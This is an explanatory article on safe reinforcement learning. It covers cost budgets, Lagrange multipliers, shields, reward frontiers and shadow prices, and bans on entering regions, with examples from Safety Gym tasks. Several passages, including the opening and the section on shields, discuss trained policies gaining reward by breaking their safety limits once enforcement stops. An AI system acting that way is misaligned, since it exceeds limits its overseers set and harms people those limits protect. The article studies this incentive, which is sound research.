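# Safety constraints on the reward frontier and constraints that forbid regions

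## Rewards, costs and limits in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score called reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more of it. A safety constraint is a rule about how the system may collect reward. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning study how to write such rules, how to impose them during training, and how much they reduce the reward the system collects.

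Suppose two simulated robots are each trained under a safety rule. One is a legged runner that earns more reward the faster it goes, but must stay below a speed limit. The other moves about a flat floor and earns reward for reaching a goal, but must keep out of certain circles on the floor, called hazards. Enforcement is whatever imposes the rule from outside the robot's own decision-making. If both robots are obeying when training ends and enforcement then stops, what does each robot do?

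For the runner, any speed above the limit earns extra reward, so further training on reward alone will push it over the limit. The second robot earns no reward for entering a hazard circle, so it has no reason to enter one if its route to the goal is clear. But if a hazard lies on the straight line to the goal, cutting across it saves time, so the second robot, much like the runner, can gain reward by breaking its rule. The two rules differ in form, since one limits an amount and the other rules out a place. They may also differ in how much reward a violation earns, which is a separate difference that is easily confused with the first.

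### Policies, rewards and costs

A robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The policy is close to random at the start of training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing a set of test tasks, gives the example of a factory arm that flails about before it has learned to assemble anything, endangering people nearby. Training runs the policy for many episodes, each an attempt from a starting position to a time limit. The training program adds up the reward and changes the network to make the actions that led to more reward more likely, but it doesn't take danger into account unless a designer builds that in.

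A designer could put a safety requirement into the reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argues instead for a separate number, called the cost, which counts violations or the use of some resource. In the simplest case, the cost is 1 on each step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The designer then sets a cost limit, or budget, which is the most cost a policy may incur. One reason the paper gives is that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which further reductions in risk make no useful difference, and a limit captures this where a penalty does not. Ray, Achiam and Amodei also expected prohibitions to carry over between tasks better than rewards do. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

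Critics of this approach object that someone still has to write the cost function, and a bad one produces an unsafe robot just as a bad reward does. Ray and colleagues replied that training programs can learn costs from human data, as they do rewards. That is fair, but it doesn't remove the objection. Keeping cost separate from reward spares the designer from guessing a trade-off between the two, but it does little to help a designer who has forgotten to count some kind of harm.

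### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model for all this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use a version with episodes of finite length, which in slightly shortened notation comes to one line:

maximize over π: E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, sₜ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at step t, and aₜ is the action the policy chooses. The function r gives the reward for that step, and c gives the cost, which is never negative. The sums run over all the steps of an episode, up to a maximum length H. E is the expected value, or the average over many episodes, which vary because the starting position, the policy's choices and the environment's response can all be partly random. The cost limit is d. The goal is to find the policy with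 the highest average total reward among those whose average total cost per episode is at most d.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) may have several cost functions, each with its own limit. Many training algorithms use discounted sums, in which later steps count for less, even when researchers report undiscounted totals.

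### Three ways to state a limit

The formula limits *expected total cost*. A runner with a budget of 25 may spend an average of 25 steps per episode above the speed limit, distributed in any way. Tetteh and Fleming illustrate how loose this limit can be with a policy that has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, although the cost in one episode out of ten is four times that budget.

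A designer concerned about those ten episodes can limit the *probability of violation* instead. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) covers seven common formulations, one of which caps the chance that the system enters an unsafe state at any point in an episode. A delivery robot, for example, might have to keep its chance of rolling into the road below 1 percent per trip. A trip with one step in the road then counts the same as a trip with fifty. The policy from the last paragraph, with violations in a tenth of its episodes, would far exceed this limit.

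These two forms are linked because the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is never more than the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace the hard problem with an easier one. If the delivery robot spends an average of at most 0.01 steps per trip in the road, its chance of being in the road at any point during a trip is at most 1 percent. A budget of 25 steps gives no such guarantee, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

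The strictest form of constraint must hold at every step. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as h(xₜ) ≤ 0 for all t, where x is the state and h is a function that is positive exactly when the state is unsafe. For a hazard circle, h could be the circle's radius minus the robot's distance from its center. Wachi and colleagues also allow the threshold to change from step to step, as when a car enters a road with a different speed limit. A single unsafe step violates such a constraint, even if the other 999 steps in a run are safe. Forbidding a region, meaning a set of states or actions that a policy may never enter or take, is a constraint of this kind.

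A budget of d = 0 amounts to the strict form, a rule for every step, because costs are never negative and their average can be zero only if practically every episode has zero cost. A limit on speed can take the strict form, as in the example of the changing speed limit, and a ban on entering hazards can take the form of a budget.

### Three ways to impose a limit

The oldest method is a *fixed penalty*. The designer picks a weight w, and the training program maximizes reward minus w times cost. OpenAI's post describes a self-driving car that receives money for each completed trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is worth the fines. Ray and colleagues point out that if the fine is too severe, the system may fail to learn anything. No formula converts an acceptable collision rate into the right fine before training starts.

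One of Tetteh and Fleming's algorithms holds the penalty weight constant for each task. They set it to roughly 0.06 to 0.15 for robots navigating among hazards, where rewards are on the order of tens, and 20 to 30 for runners under a speed limit, where rewards are on the order of thousands. The weights differ this much because the penalty has to scale with the reward.

A *Lagrange multiplier* does the adjusting automatically. The designer chooses the acceptable outcome, the limit d, and the training program changes the penalty weight, now written λ, until the policy meets it. Training alternates between improving the policy on reward minus λ times cost and updating λ by a rule that Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, write as

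λ ← max(0, λ + η(J − d))

where J is the policy's current average cost per episode and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the steps. While cost exceeds the limit, λ rises. When cost is below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero.

Some numbers help. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, list typical settings of d = 25, a starting λ of 0.001 and η = 0.035. Suppose that the policy averages 45 units of cost in its first batch of episodes. The excess is 20, and 0.035 × 20 = 0.7, so λ goes from 0.001 to 0.701. A unit of cost, which had been almost free, now cancels 0.701 units of reward, and the next policy update will favor safer behavior. Say the average falls to 30. The excess is 5 and λ climbs again, by 0.175, to 0.876. If the average then drops to 15, ten below the limit, λ comes down by 0.35 to 0.526 and the pressure eases. (The actual code passes the excess through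 an optimizer called Adam, which rescales each step, so a real multiplier would climb more slowly than this.)

λ thus works as a price on cost, and one that can swing. Ji and colleagues warn that a high learning rate makes it oscillate, while a low one slows training down. The update also depends on nothing but the average: two policies with the same mean cost move λ by the same amount, even if one of them has its violations bunched in a few terrible episodes. And with neural networks, Tetteh and Fleming note, the method does not guarantee that the final policy meets even the average limit.

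Penalties and multipliers change the policy, whereas a *shield*, also called a safety filter, leaves the policy unchanged and overrides any action that isn't allowed. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a list of allowed actions for each state. If the policy chooses an action on the list, the shield lets it through. Otherwise, the shield substitutes an allowed action. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), the substitute may be a safe default, such as braking, or the safe action closest to the original.

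*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a grid on which an agent must reach a goal across slippery ground next to lava. At every training step, the shield applies a yes-or-no mask to the possible moves, and the agent can choose only from those marked yes. Building the mask requires some knowledge of how the environment responds to each move. According to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these dynamics are typically not known beforehand, so the shield has to rely on cautious estimates of them.

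How much safe behavior remains after enforcement stops depends largely on the enforcement method. A multiplier is a number in the training program that disappears when training ends, but the policy it helped shape remains. A shield may leave much less behind, because a policy that is always blocked from entering a forbidden region may never receive a signal against trying. Designers can add such a signal, and the 2025 survey describes systems in which a human blocks dangerous actions and the agent also receives a penalty for each blocked attempt, so that over time it stops making them. The survey also suggests using a shield early in training and gradually removing it as the policy becomes safe on its own.

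### The benchmark tasks

Safety Gym, OpenAI's 2019 set of tasks, has three robots, which are Point, which turns and drives on a plane; the wheeled Car; and the four-legged Doggo. Each robot can attempt three tasks: reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the collection in 2023 as Safety-Gymnasium, partly because software that the original depended on was no longer updated, and they added more robots and tasks, including running under a speed limit. Task names combine the robot, the task and a difficulty level, so PointGoal1 is the Point robot on the goal task at level 1.

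In the speed-limited tasks, standard simulated bodies such as Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah collect more reward by moving faster. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page defines the cost as 1 on each step in which the body's speed exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The designers set the threshold at half the top speed that each body reached after a million steps of unconstrained training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The thresholds are about 3.21 for HalfCheetah, 2.62 for Ant and 0.74 for Hopper. Training on reward alone therefore reaches speeds well above the limit. Thresholds have changed between versions (Hopper's was 0.37 in the earlier one), so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

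In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* navigation task, the robot receives reward on each step for the distance it has gained toward the goal, plus a bonus on arrival, after which the goal moves elsewhere. Level 1 has eight hazards. Level 2 has ten, along with ten fragile vases that the robot must not disturb. The simulator shuffles the layout for every episode, so a policy has to steer by its readings of where the hazards are rather than memorize one safe route. The robot can drive straight through hazards, but whether this saves time depends on where they are.

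Sources disagree on how to calculate the cost. On Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* page, a hazard's cost grows with the robot's depth inside the circle. Ray and colleagues, and Tetteh and Fleming after them, instead count a flat 1 for each unsafe step, which makes budgets easier to read.

The usual limit for both families of task is 25 units of cost per episode of 1,000 steps. Safety Gym doesn't prescribe a limit, but Ray and colleagues chose 25 for their experiments, and Ji and colleagues and Tetteh and Fleming kept it. If each step in violation costs one unit, this limit allows violations on an average of 2.5 percent of steps. The same limit applies to hazards and speed, so a robot can spend 25 steps of every episode inside the hazard circles and still comply, even though the constraint looks like a ban on entering them.

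## Constraints on the reward frontier

Tightening a safety limit usually lowers the reward that a system can earn within it. The size of this loss also indicates how much the system could gain by going over the limit, so both can be read from one curve.

The reward frontier is the curve of R*(d) against the cost limit d, where R*(d) is the highest average reward among policies whose average cost per episode is at most d. No policy lies above this curve, and most trained policies lie somewhat below it.

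### Three policies

In a simplified version of the legged runner example, the runner has only three policies. Cost is the number of steps per episode it spends running too fast. The slow policy has a cost of 0 and earns a reward of 10. The medium policy has a cost of 40 and earns 22, and the fast policy has a cost of 100 and earns 30. The designer can also mix policies by drawing one at random, with any odds, at the start of each episode.

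With a cost limit of 25, only the slow policy complies on its own. Using the medium policy in 62.5 percent of episodes and the slow one in the rest also meets the limit and earns more reward. The average cost is 0.625 × 40 = 25, and the average reward is 0.625 × 22 + 0.375 × 10 = 17.5. Mixing slow with fast at the same average cost adds only 5 to the slow policy's reward, for a total of 15. So R*(25) = 17.5, and the best mix has an average cost equal to the limit.

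| Cost limit | Best mix | Best reward | Gain from one more unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | slow | 10 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 62.5% medium, 37.5% slow | 17.5 | 0.30 |
| 40 | medium | 22 | 0.13 |
| 70 | 50% medium, 50% fast | 26 | 0.13 |
| 100 | fast | 30 | 0 |
| 150 | fast | 30 | 0 |

### Why the frontier rises and flattens

The frontier can't fall as the limit loosens, because any policy that meets a limit of 25 also meets a limit of 26. It flattens because policies can be mixed. If we use the best policy for a limit of 20 in half of the episodes and the best policy for a limit of 60 in the other half, the average cost is at most 40 and the average reward is halfway between the two policies' rewards, so R*(40) must be at least that high. The same argument works for any two limits and any split of the episodes. The frontier is therefore concave, which means that its slope never increases. In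 the example, the best mix first uses the source that gives the most extra reward per unit of cost, 0.3, and uses the other source only when the first runs out.

Real policies rarely toss a coin at the start of an episode, but the frontier is concave even without the toss. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* for ordinary policies, which choose each action from the current state alone. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the share of time it spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward and total cost are each a weighted sum of these shares. For any two policies, some single policy has exactly the average of their occupancy measures, so it has the same average reward and cost as a fair coin toss between the two.

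Measured curves have the expected shape. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained an agent that takes its budget as an input, so they could test it at several budgets without retraining. On the CarGoal1 navigation task, its reward was 26.2 at a budget of 0, 30.1 at 5, 32.2 at 15 and 33.3 at 25. The first five units of budget added about 0.8 of reward each, the next ten about 0.2 each, and the last ten about 0.1 each. These figures are only a lower bound on the frontier, because the agent learns to avoid going over budget in any single episode, which is stricter than an average limit. A simpler agent that only had to keep its average cost below 25 earned 36.7.

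### The slope is a price

The shadow price of the constraint is the slope of the frontier at a given limit, or the extra reward gained by allowing one more unit of cost. It is 0.3 for any limit below 40, about 0.13 from 40 up to 100, and zero from 100 on.

The shadow price equals the Lagrange multiplier λ at the optimum, as the three policies show. A training program with multiplier λ maximizes reward minus λ times cost. At λ = 0.3, the slow policy scores 10, the medium policy scores 22 − 12 = 10, and the fast policy scores 30 − 30 = 0. Slow and medium tie, so every mix of the two also scores 10, including the one that costs exactly 25. At λ = 0.2, the medium policy scores highest, with 14, but its cost of 40 exceeds the limit. At λ = 0.4, the slow policy scores highest and uses none of the budget. The best mix at a limit of 25 is therefore optimal only when λ = 0.3.

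This also suggests one reason multipliers oscillate in training. As λ drifts across 0.3, the cost of the best response jumps between 0 and 40 and is never 25. A neural network changes more gradually than a choice among three fixed policies, which makes the jump less abrupt but doesn't necessarily remove it.

For each value of λ, the best penalized score plus λ times d is also a ceiling on the reward attainable within the limit d. For a limit of 25, the ceiling is 14 + 5 = 19 at λ = 0.2, 10 + 7.5 = 17.5 at λ = 0.3, and 10 + 10 = 20 at λ = 0.4. In general optimization problems, the lowest ceiling can be higher than the best attainable reward, and the difference is called the duality gap. Paternain and colleagues prove that the two are equal here, as long as rewards are bounded and some policy's cost is strictly below the limit. A limit of zero can never meet the second condition, since costs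 are not negative. Penalties and limits therefore trace out the same frontier, but it is hard to know which penalty corresponds to which limit, as the previous section described.

At a corner of the frontier, more than one multiplier supports the same policy. Raising the cost limit from 40 to 41 would gain 0.13 in reward, and lowering it to 39 would lose 0.3, so any multiplier between 0.13 and 0.3 supports the medium policy.

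### Binding and slack constraints

A constraint is binding if every reward-maximizing policy would break it, so that it lowers the best attainable reward. It is slack if some reward-maximizing policy already satisfies it. For the runner, the fast policy maximizes reward, so any cost limit below 100 is binding and any limit of 100 or more is slack. Because the frontier is concave, its slope is positive wherever some higher limit would allow more reward. A binding limit therefore always has a positive price, and a slack one has a price of zero.

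Complementary slackness is the condition that, at the optimum, the multiplier times the unused budget equals zero. So if the best policy leaves some budget unused, the multiplier is zero and more budget would add no reward. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) lists this as one of four conditions that together guarantee that a policy is optimal. The others are that the policy meets the constraint, that the multiplier is not negative, and that in every state it reaches, the policy picks the action that maximizes long-run reward minus the multiplier times cost.

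The converse of the rule is false, because a policy can use its whole budget even when the shadow price is zero, as the fast policy does at a limit of exactly 100. A measured cost equal to the limit is therefore weak evidence that the limit is reducing the reward.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires found something close to this on the speed-limited tasks. Their agents used most of their budgets by running at unsafe speeds early in the episode and then slowing down, yet rewards were similar across budgets from 0 to 25. With Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, larger budgets sometimes lowered the reward. The true frontier can't slope downward, so the drop must come from training, and the researchers suspect that the change of pace destabilizes the body. The gain is small because doubling a runner's speed for 25 steps out of 1,000 adds only about 2.5 percent to the distance it covers. The speed limit is strongly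 binding, since removing it entirely would let the body run about twice as fast, but a budget of 25 provides very little of that gain.

Some systems use the multiplier itself to judge whether a state is safe. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023) trained a highway-driving planner with a separate multiplier for each state, predicted by a neural network. A value of zero means the car is safe and the constraint has no effect there. A finite positive value means the car is on the boundary of the safe set, and an infinite one (in practice, any value above a threshold) means no action can satisfy the constraint.

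### The boundary theorem

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) turns the observation about spending into a theorem. If some policy meets the limit, but no policy that maximizes reward without the limit does, then every optimal policy under the limit uses all of it, with a cost of exactly d. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions and with discounted totals, and it compares all stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state.

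The proof is by contradiction and uses mixing again:

1. Suppose that an optimal compliant policy has a cost C below d, so that it leaves some budget unused.
2. Take any policy that maximizes reward without the limit. By assumption, its cost K is above d. Its reward must also be strictly higher than the compliant policy's. If the two were equal, the compliant policy would itself be an unconstrained maximizer that meets the limit, and the theorem assumes that there are none.
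3. Mix the two policies, with a small weight m on the unconstrained one. The cost of the mix is (1 − m)C + mK, which stays within d as long as m is at most (d − C)/(K − C). Both differences are positive, so there is room for some m above zero.
4. The mix complies with the limit and earns more than the policy that was supposedly optimal, which is a contradiction.

Someone might propose, for the runner's limit of 25, an even mix of slow and medium, with a cost of 20 and a reward of 16. The unconstrained maximizer is the fast policy, whose cost is 80 higher than the mix's, so m can be as large as 5/80, or one sixteenth. That weight on the fast policy raises the cost to 25 and the reward to 16.875. This is below the best possible reward of 17.5, but the proof only requires an improvement.

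The theorem determines how much of the allowed cost an optimal policy uses, but not how the policy distributes that cost across situations. In the runner's best mix, 62.5 percent of episodes have a cost of 40, well over the limit of 25, and the rest have no cost. In a more extreme example from Chong and colleagues, a person has a small chance of winning the lottery, and a rule limits the expected share of time spent broke to 0.3. If the person doesn't win, the only compliant choice is to go without a yacht, which leaves part of the allowance unused. The optimal plan uses the remainder if the person wins. When the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the plan has the winner squander everything, and the average still meets the rule. The incentive to use the full limit therefore extends to rare situations, where a violation barely changes the average. Applying the limit separately to each branch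 removes this loophole, as Chong and colleagues note, but it also prevents the policy from trading cost between branches.

### Turning unused budget into reward

The theorem is about the best possible policy. Fan and colleagues have a separate result for the many suboptimal policies that training passes through. It concerns the reward gradient g_r and the cost gradient g_c, which are the directions of change in the network's parameters that raise reward and cost fastest. If their inner product is positive, the two gradients are aligned, meaning that a small step along g_c also raises reward.

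Now take a policy that complies with u units of budget to spare, and move it along the cost gradient far enough to use a fraction β of u. To a first approximation, the reward changes by

β × u × ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²

When the gradients are aligned, the change is a gain, and the policy still satisfies the constraint with a little of the budget unused. The result requires the gradients to vary smoothly and the unused budget to be small enough for the approximation to hold.

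To check the formula, suppose the runner's policy has one parameter p, the share of episodes that use the medium policy instead of the slow one. Raising p from 0 to 1 adds 12 to the reward and 40 to the cost, so the gradients are 12 and 40, and the ratio in the formula is 12 × 40 / 40² = 0.3, which is again the shadow price. At p = 0.5, the policy has a cost of 20, which is 5 units below the limit. Using 80 percent of those units raises the reward by 0.8 × 5 × 0.3 = 1.2, from 16 to 17.2.

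If the gradients are not aligned, using the budget gains no reward or even loses some. Fan and colleagues note that an unused budget does not always mean lost reward. A navigating robot far from any hazard could raise its cost by driving to one, but it would earn nothing for doing so. The chance of reward beyond the limit pushes a policy toward it, and the direction of that push can differ between policies, even under the same rule.

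### A price measured on a drone

Shadow prices are hard to measure in most reinforcement learning tasks because nobody knows the true frontier. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, November 2026) avoids this difficulty with a smaller problem, in which the learner makes one choice per episode, so a linear program can find the best compliant policy.

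One of the two test beds is a simulated drone that must reach a height of 1 meter while random forces disturb it. Each episode starts from one of 600 combinations of starting state and payload, and the learner picks one of six controllers. Faster controllers track the target more closely but overshoot it more. The cost is the overshoot, and instead of maximizing a reward, the learner tries to minimize a loss, the tracking error. Without the limit on cost, the best policy overshoots by about 2.0 cm on average. No policy can average less than about 0.44 cm.

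Tightening the limit from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raised the lowest achievable loss from 0.116 to 0.292 and the multiplier from 0.11 to 6.04. At an intermediate limit of 1.75 cm, the multiplier was 1.16. The multiplier is the reduction in loss per unit of a rescaled cost, and the safety margins in the paper imply that one unit is about 20 cm of overshoot. Loosening the limit by a millimeter would therefore cut the loss by about 0.03 at 0.5 cm, but by only about 0.0006 at 2 cm, where the limit barely binds. The effect is roughly fifty times larger at the tighter limit, even though the rule and the controllers are the same.

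The steepness depends on the task. In the other test bed, the learner picks one of eight thermostat schedules for a building, with energy use as the loss and discomfort as the cost. Discomfort is measured in degree-hours per day outside the comfort band, and the policy that uses the least energy reaches 34.9. Tightening the discomfort limit from 30 to 2 raised the multiplier only from 0.10 to 0.34.

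Pandit and colleagues also tried capping the penalty weight at 0.1, below the shadow price. The drone's overshoot stayed near 2.0 cm, against a limit of 1.75 cm. In the building, discomfort stayed near 29 for the whole run, almost three times its limit of 10. With the cap at 5 or more, overshoot and discomfort settled at or very near their limits. The previous section described the same difficulty with fixed fines. A fine has to match the shadow price to hold the limit, and the shadow price changes whenever the limit does.

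A policy that exceeds the limit can beat the best compliant policy's reward by at most the shadow price times the excess. For the runner at a limit of 25, the medium policy is 15 units over and gains 4.5, which equals the bound of 0.3 × 15. The fast policy is 75 units over and gains 12.5, well under its bound of 22.5. A low shadow price therefore guarantees that small violations gain little, but a large violation could still gain a lot. Later sections discuss whether a trained policy pursues that gain once nothing enforces the limit.

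### Where trained policies stop

The boundary theorem may not fully carry over to neural networks, because its proof relies on being able to mix any two policies, and a network may not be able to represent the mix. Suppose the runner must permanently commit to one of its three policies. At a limit of 25, its best option is the slow policy, which uses none of the budget even though the limit is binding.

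Fan and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the network can reach the same best reward as the full set of policies. Paternain and colleagues bound the duality gap. If the network can approximate any policy to within an error of ε, the dual problem that multiplier methods solve has a value within a multiple of ε of the true optimum. The multiple grows with the shadow price and with the weight given to later steps. They caution that most networks in this field output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network can't split its choices evenly between swerving left and swerving right without also giving some probability to driving straight ahead.

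Training may not find the optimum even if the network can represent it. It can stall at a policy that no small change improves, and such policies may lie well inside the cost limit. Fan and colleagues argue that existing algorithms often stop there because they treat all policies within the limit alike. Their method, BSPG, treats these policies differently according to how far their cost is from the limit. Each update follows the reward gradient, after removing any component that would change the cost, and also pushes the cost toward the limit in proportion to the gap, down if the policy is over the limit and up if it is under. They prove that, with exact gradients and suitable step sizes, the gap shrinks to zero from either side.

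On the PointGoal1 navigation task, BSPG earned a higher reward than two earlier algorithms, CRPO and ESPO. It kept its cost near the limit, while the other two settled well below it. BSPG is designed to operate near the limit, so its higher reward is more informative than its position, and is what we would expect if the limit is binding. But this was a single task with two comparison algorithms, and the three methods differ in more than how close they stay to the limit.

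Moghimi and Ávila Pires give detailed numbers for five versions of their agent on the same task, with a limit of 25. Three versions had to meet the limit on average, and the other two had to keep the excess over the limit in each episode close to zero.

| Type of limit and training | Reward | Average cost | Episodes over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, plain agent | 28.5 | 26.2 | 38.5% |
| Average, agent also tracks remaining budget | 27.4 | 24.9 | 37.3% |
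| Average, one agent for all budgets | 25.9 | 23.7 | 35.2% |
| Per episode, one agent for all budgets | 25.4 | 12.0 | 7.7% |
| Per episode, agent for this budget only | 23.3 | 1.9 | 0.9% |

All three agents with an average limit ended within 1.3 units of it, and the plain one slightly exceeded it. The theorem predicts this pattern for a binding constraint. The other two agents stopped far inside the average limit, but they were under a stricter rule, so they don't contradict the theorem. From the fourth row to the first, reward rises by about 0.2 for each extra unit of cost.

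Other tasks fit this pattern less well. On CarGoal1, the plain agent stopped at an average cost of 19.2, nearly 6 units below its limit. On PointCircle2, a task without goals to reach, it stopped at a cost of 5.1 with a reward of 42.8, while the version trained for all budgets at once reached a cost of 25.4 and a reward of 43.4. The 20 extra units of cost came with only 0.6 more reward, so there was little reason to use them. An agent that stops below its limit may have failed to find the frontier or may have reached a nearly flat part of it, and we can't tell which from the cost alone.

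It is also unclear whether a policy should use its whole budget. Fan and colleagues score algorithms on how close their cost comes to the limit, so unused budget counts as an error. This is reasonable if reducing risk below the limit has no value, which is how Ray and colleagues justified limits. But if the designer picked 25 as a rough guess at what is tolerable, an agent that earns slightly less reward at half the cost may be better. BSPG's second part also pushes cost upward whether or not this increases reward, so under a slack limit it would create violations without any benefit.

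The same reasoning applies when a rule forbids a region instead of limiting speed or some other amount. Paternain and colleagues tested their theory on a grid where an agent loses a point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. The agent can cross by either of two bridges, and the shorter route uses the unsafe one. The rule required the agent to stay off the unsafe bridge with 99 percent probability, and the trained agent learned to take the longer route. That route loses more points, so the constraint is binding, and the best compliant policy would still use the unsafe bridge on the 1 percent of trips that the rule allows.

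## Constraints that forbid a region

The unsafe bridge was a forbidden region on the agent's shortest route. Many places a designer might forbid aren't on any useful route, so banning them doesn't reduce the reward an agent can earn. How much a ban limits reward therefore depends on the task and the layout as well as on the ban.

### States from which entry is inevitable

A ban can cover actions, such as pressing the wrong button, or states, such as being inside a hazard circle. Bans on actions are easier to satisfy because a policy chooses its actions directly. The states it reaches also depend on the physics of its body and surroundings, so banning some states rules out the states that lead to them as well.

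A car is approaching a road closure that it can't steer around, and its brakes can reduce its speed by at most a = 5 meters per second every second. From speed v, it needs a distance of v²/(2a), or v²/10, to stop. That is 40 meters at 20 meters per second and 10 meters at half that speed. A car traveling at 20 meters per second, 30 meters from the closure, hasn't violated the constraint yet, but even under full braking it will reach the closure at 10 meters per second. To stay out of the closure, the car must also avoid every combination of speed and distance in which the distance is less than v²/10.

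Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, call a state unrecoverable if no sequence of future actions can prevent an eventual violation. The usual way to find such states is to compute

V(s) = min over π of [ max over t of h(sₜ) ]

where s is the starting state and h, as before, is positive exactly when a state is unsafe. The inner part gives the worst moment of the future under a given policy, and the outer part selects the policy whose worst moment is mildest. If V(s) is zero or less, at least one policy can stay out of the region forever. The states with this property make up the persistent safe set. For the car, h could be minus the distance to the closure. From 50 meters away at 20 meters per second, full braking stops the car 10 meters short, so V is −10 and the state is safe. From 30 meters away, V is positive.

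Finding this set requires accurate knowledge of the system. If the designer is unsure about the brakes and assumes they are half as strong as they really are, the calculated stopping distance at 20 meters per second doubles from 40 to 80 meters, and the car loses 40 meters of usable road. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, note that the largest safe set is usually unknown, and that policies trained with an overly small one explore less and earn less reward. Some of the reward lost under a ban can therefore come from a cautious estimate of the safe set's boundary.

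### Prohibitions and prices

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished between forbidding an act and charging for it. According to a 1985 summary in the magazine *Regulation*, he defined a sanction as a penalty for doing what is forbidden, and a price as money paid for doing what is permitted. A sanction divides acts into a permitted zone and a forbidden zone, and the loss to the actor jumps at the line between them. A price usually has no jump, because a little more of the activity costs a little more money.

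The typical sanction far exceeds what most people would gain from the offense, so few of them are close to indifferent between complying and offending, and a moderately larger penalty changes their behavior little. Moving the line between permitted and forbidden conduct changes it much more. Under a price, many people are close to indifferent, so changing the amount affects what they do.

A penalty in reinforcement learning can act as a tradeoff against reward or, if it is large enough, as a ban on a region. Suppose that a robot loses 1 unit of reward by going around a hazard, while cutting through takes 5 steps inside it. With a penalty of w per step, the robot does better by cutting through when w is below 0.2. Raising w from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore changes the best route. Raising it from 3 to 9 doesn't, although moving the hazard would. Some tasks also have no sudden jump in cost at the hazard's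 boundary. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks, includes hazards whose cost grows with how far the robot penetrates them, so the cost is close to zero at the edge.

Cooter recommended sanctions where officials know the right level of an activity but can't measure the harm in each case, and prices where they can measure the harm but don't know the right level. In *Irredeemable Acts, Rent Seeking, and the Limits of the Legal System*, De Geest (2014) restates the distinction as prices for activities whose best amount is above zero and sanctions for those whose best amount is zero, such as violence. By this standard, a designer should price a robot's energy use but prohibit the robot from hitting people. De Geest adds that lawmakers often confuse the two. For example, speeding fines typically rise for repeat offenders, which makes no sense if the fine is the price of the extra risk.

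The philosopher Robert Nozick made a related distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by treating rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing the total number of rights violations. So a person may not violate someone's rights to prevent five other violations. A cost function can't express this because it only adds up violations, and one is fewer than five. Setting the budget to zero doesn't change this, since the budget still limits only the total.

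The standard hazard tasks are even further from a prohibition. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that need to avoid hazardous regions, but sets the usual limit of 25 units of cost over 1,000 steps. If each step inside a region adds one unit and a crossing takes 5 steps, the limit allows five crossings per episode. The best plan is to cross where doing so gains the most reward per step inside, and the Lagrange multiplier is the penalty, in units of reward, for each of those steps.

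An allowance also doesn't account for how violations are spread over an episode. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps instead. A robot that clips 25 hazard edges for one step each has the same total cost as a robot that spends 25 steps in a row inside a hazard, but the first would score 1 on this measure and the second would score 25.

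A cost budget can even reverse which behavior is safest. Brahmanage and Kumar extend the persistent safe set to budgets by including every state from which some policy can keep future cost within the remaining budget. Suppose the closed stretch of road is 5 meters long and each twentieth of a second inside it costs 1 unit. The car that is 30 meters away at 20 meters per second can't avoid entering. If it keeps its speed, it crosses in a quarter of a second, at a cost of 5. If it brakes all the way, crossing costs about 12. With 5 units left, the state therefore counts as safe only because the car can drive through without braking. If the closed stretch is a pedestrian crossing, the designer wants the car to brake.

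### Form and incentive in four cases

A constraint's form is what it restricts, such as an amount or a region, and the incentive to break it is the reward for doing so. *CRAX* represents hazards, speed limits, height limits, contact between certain limbs and the ground, and the boundary of a permitted area as costs under adjustable limits. This shared format doesn't determine whether a violation would increase the reward.

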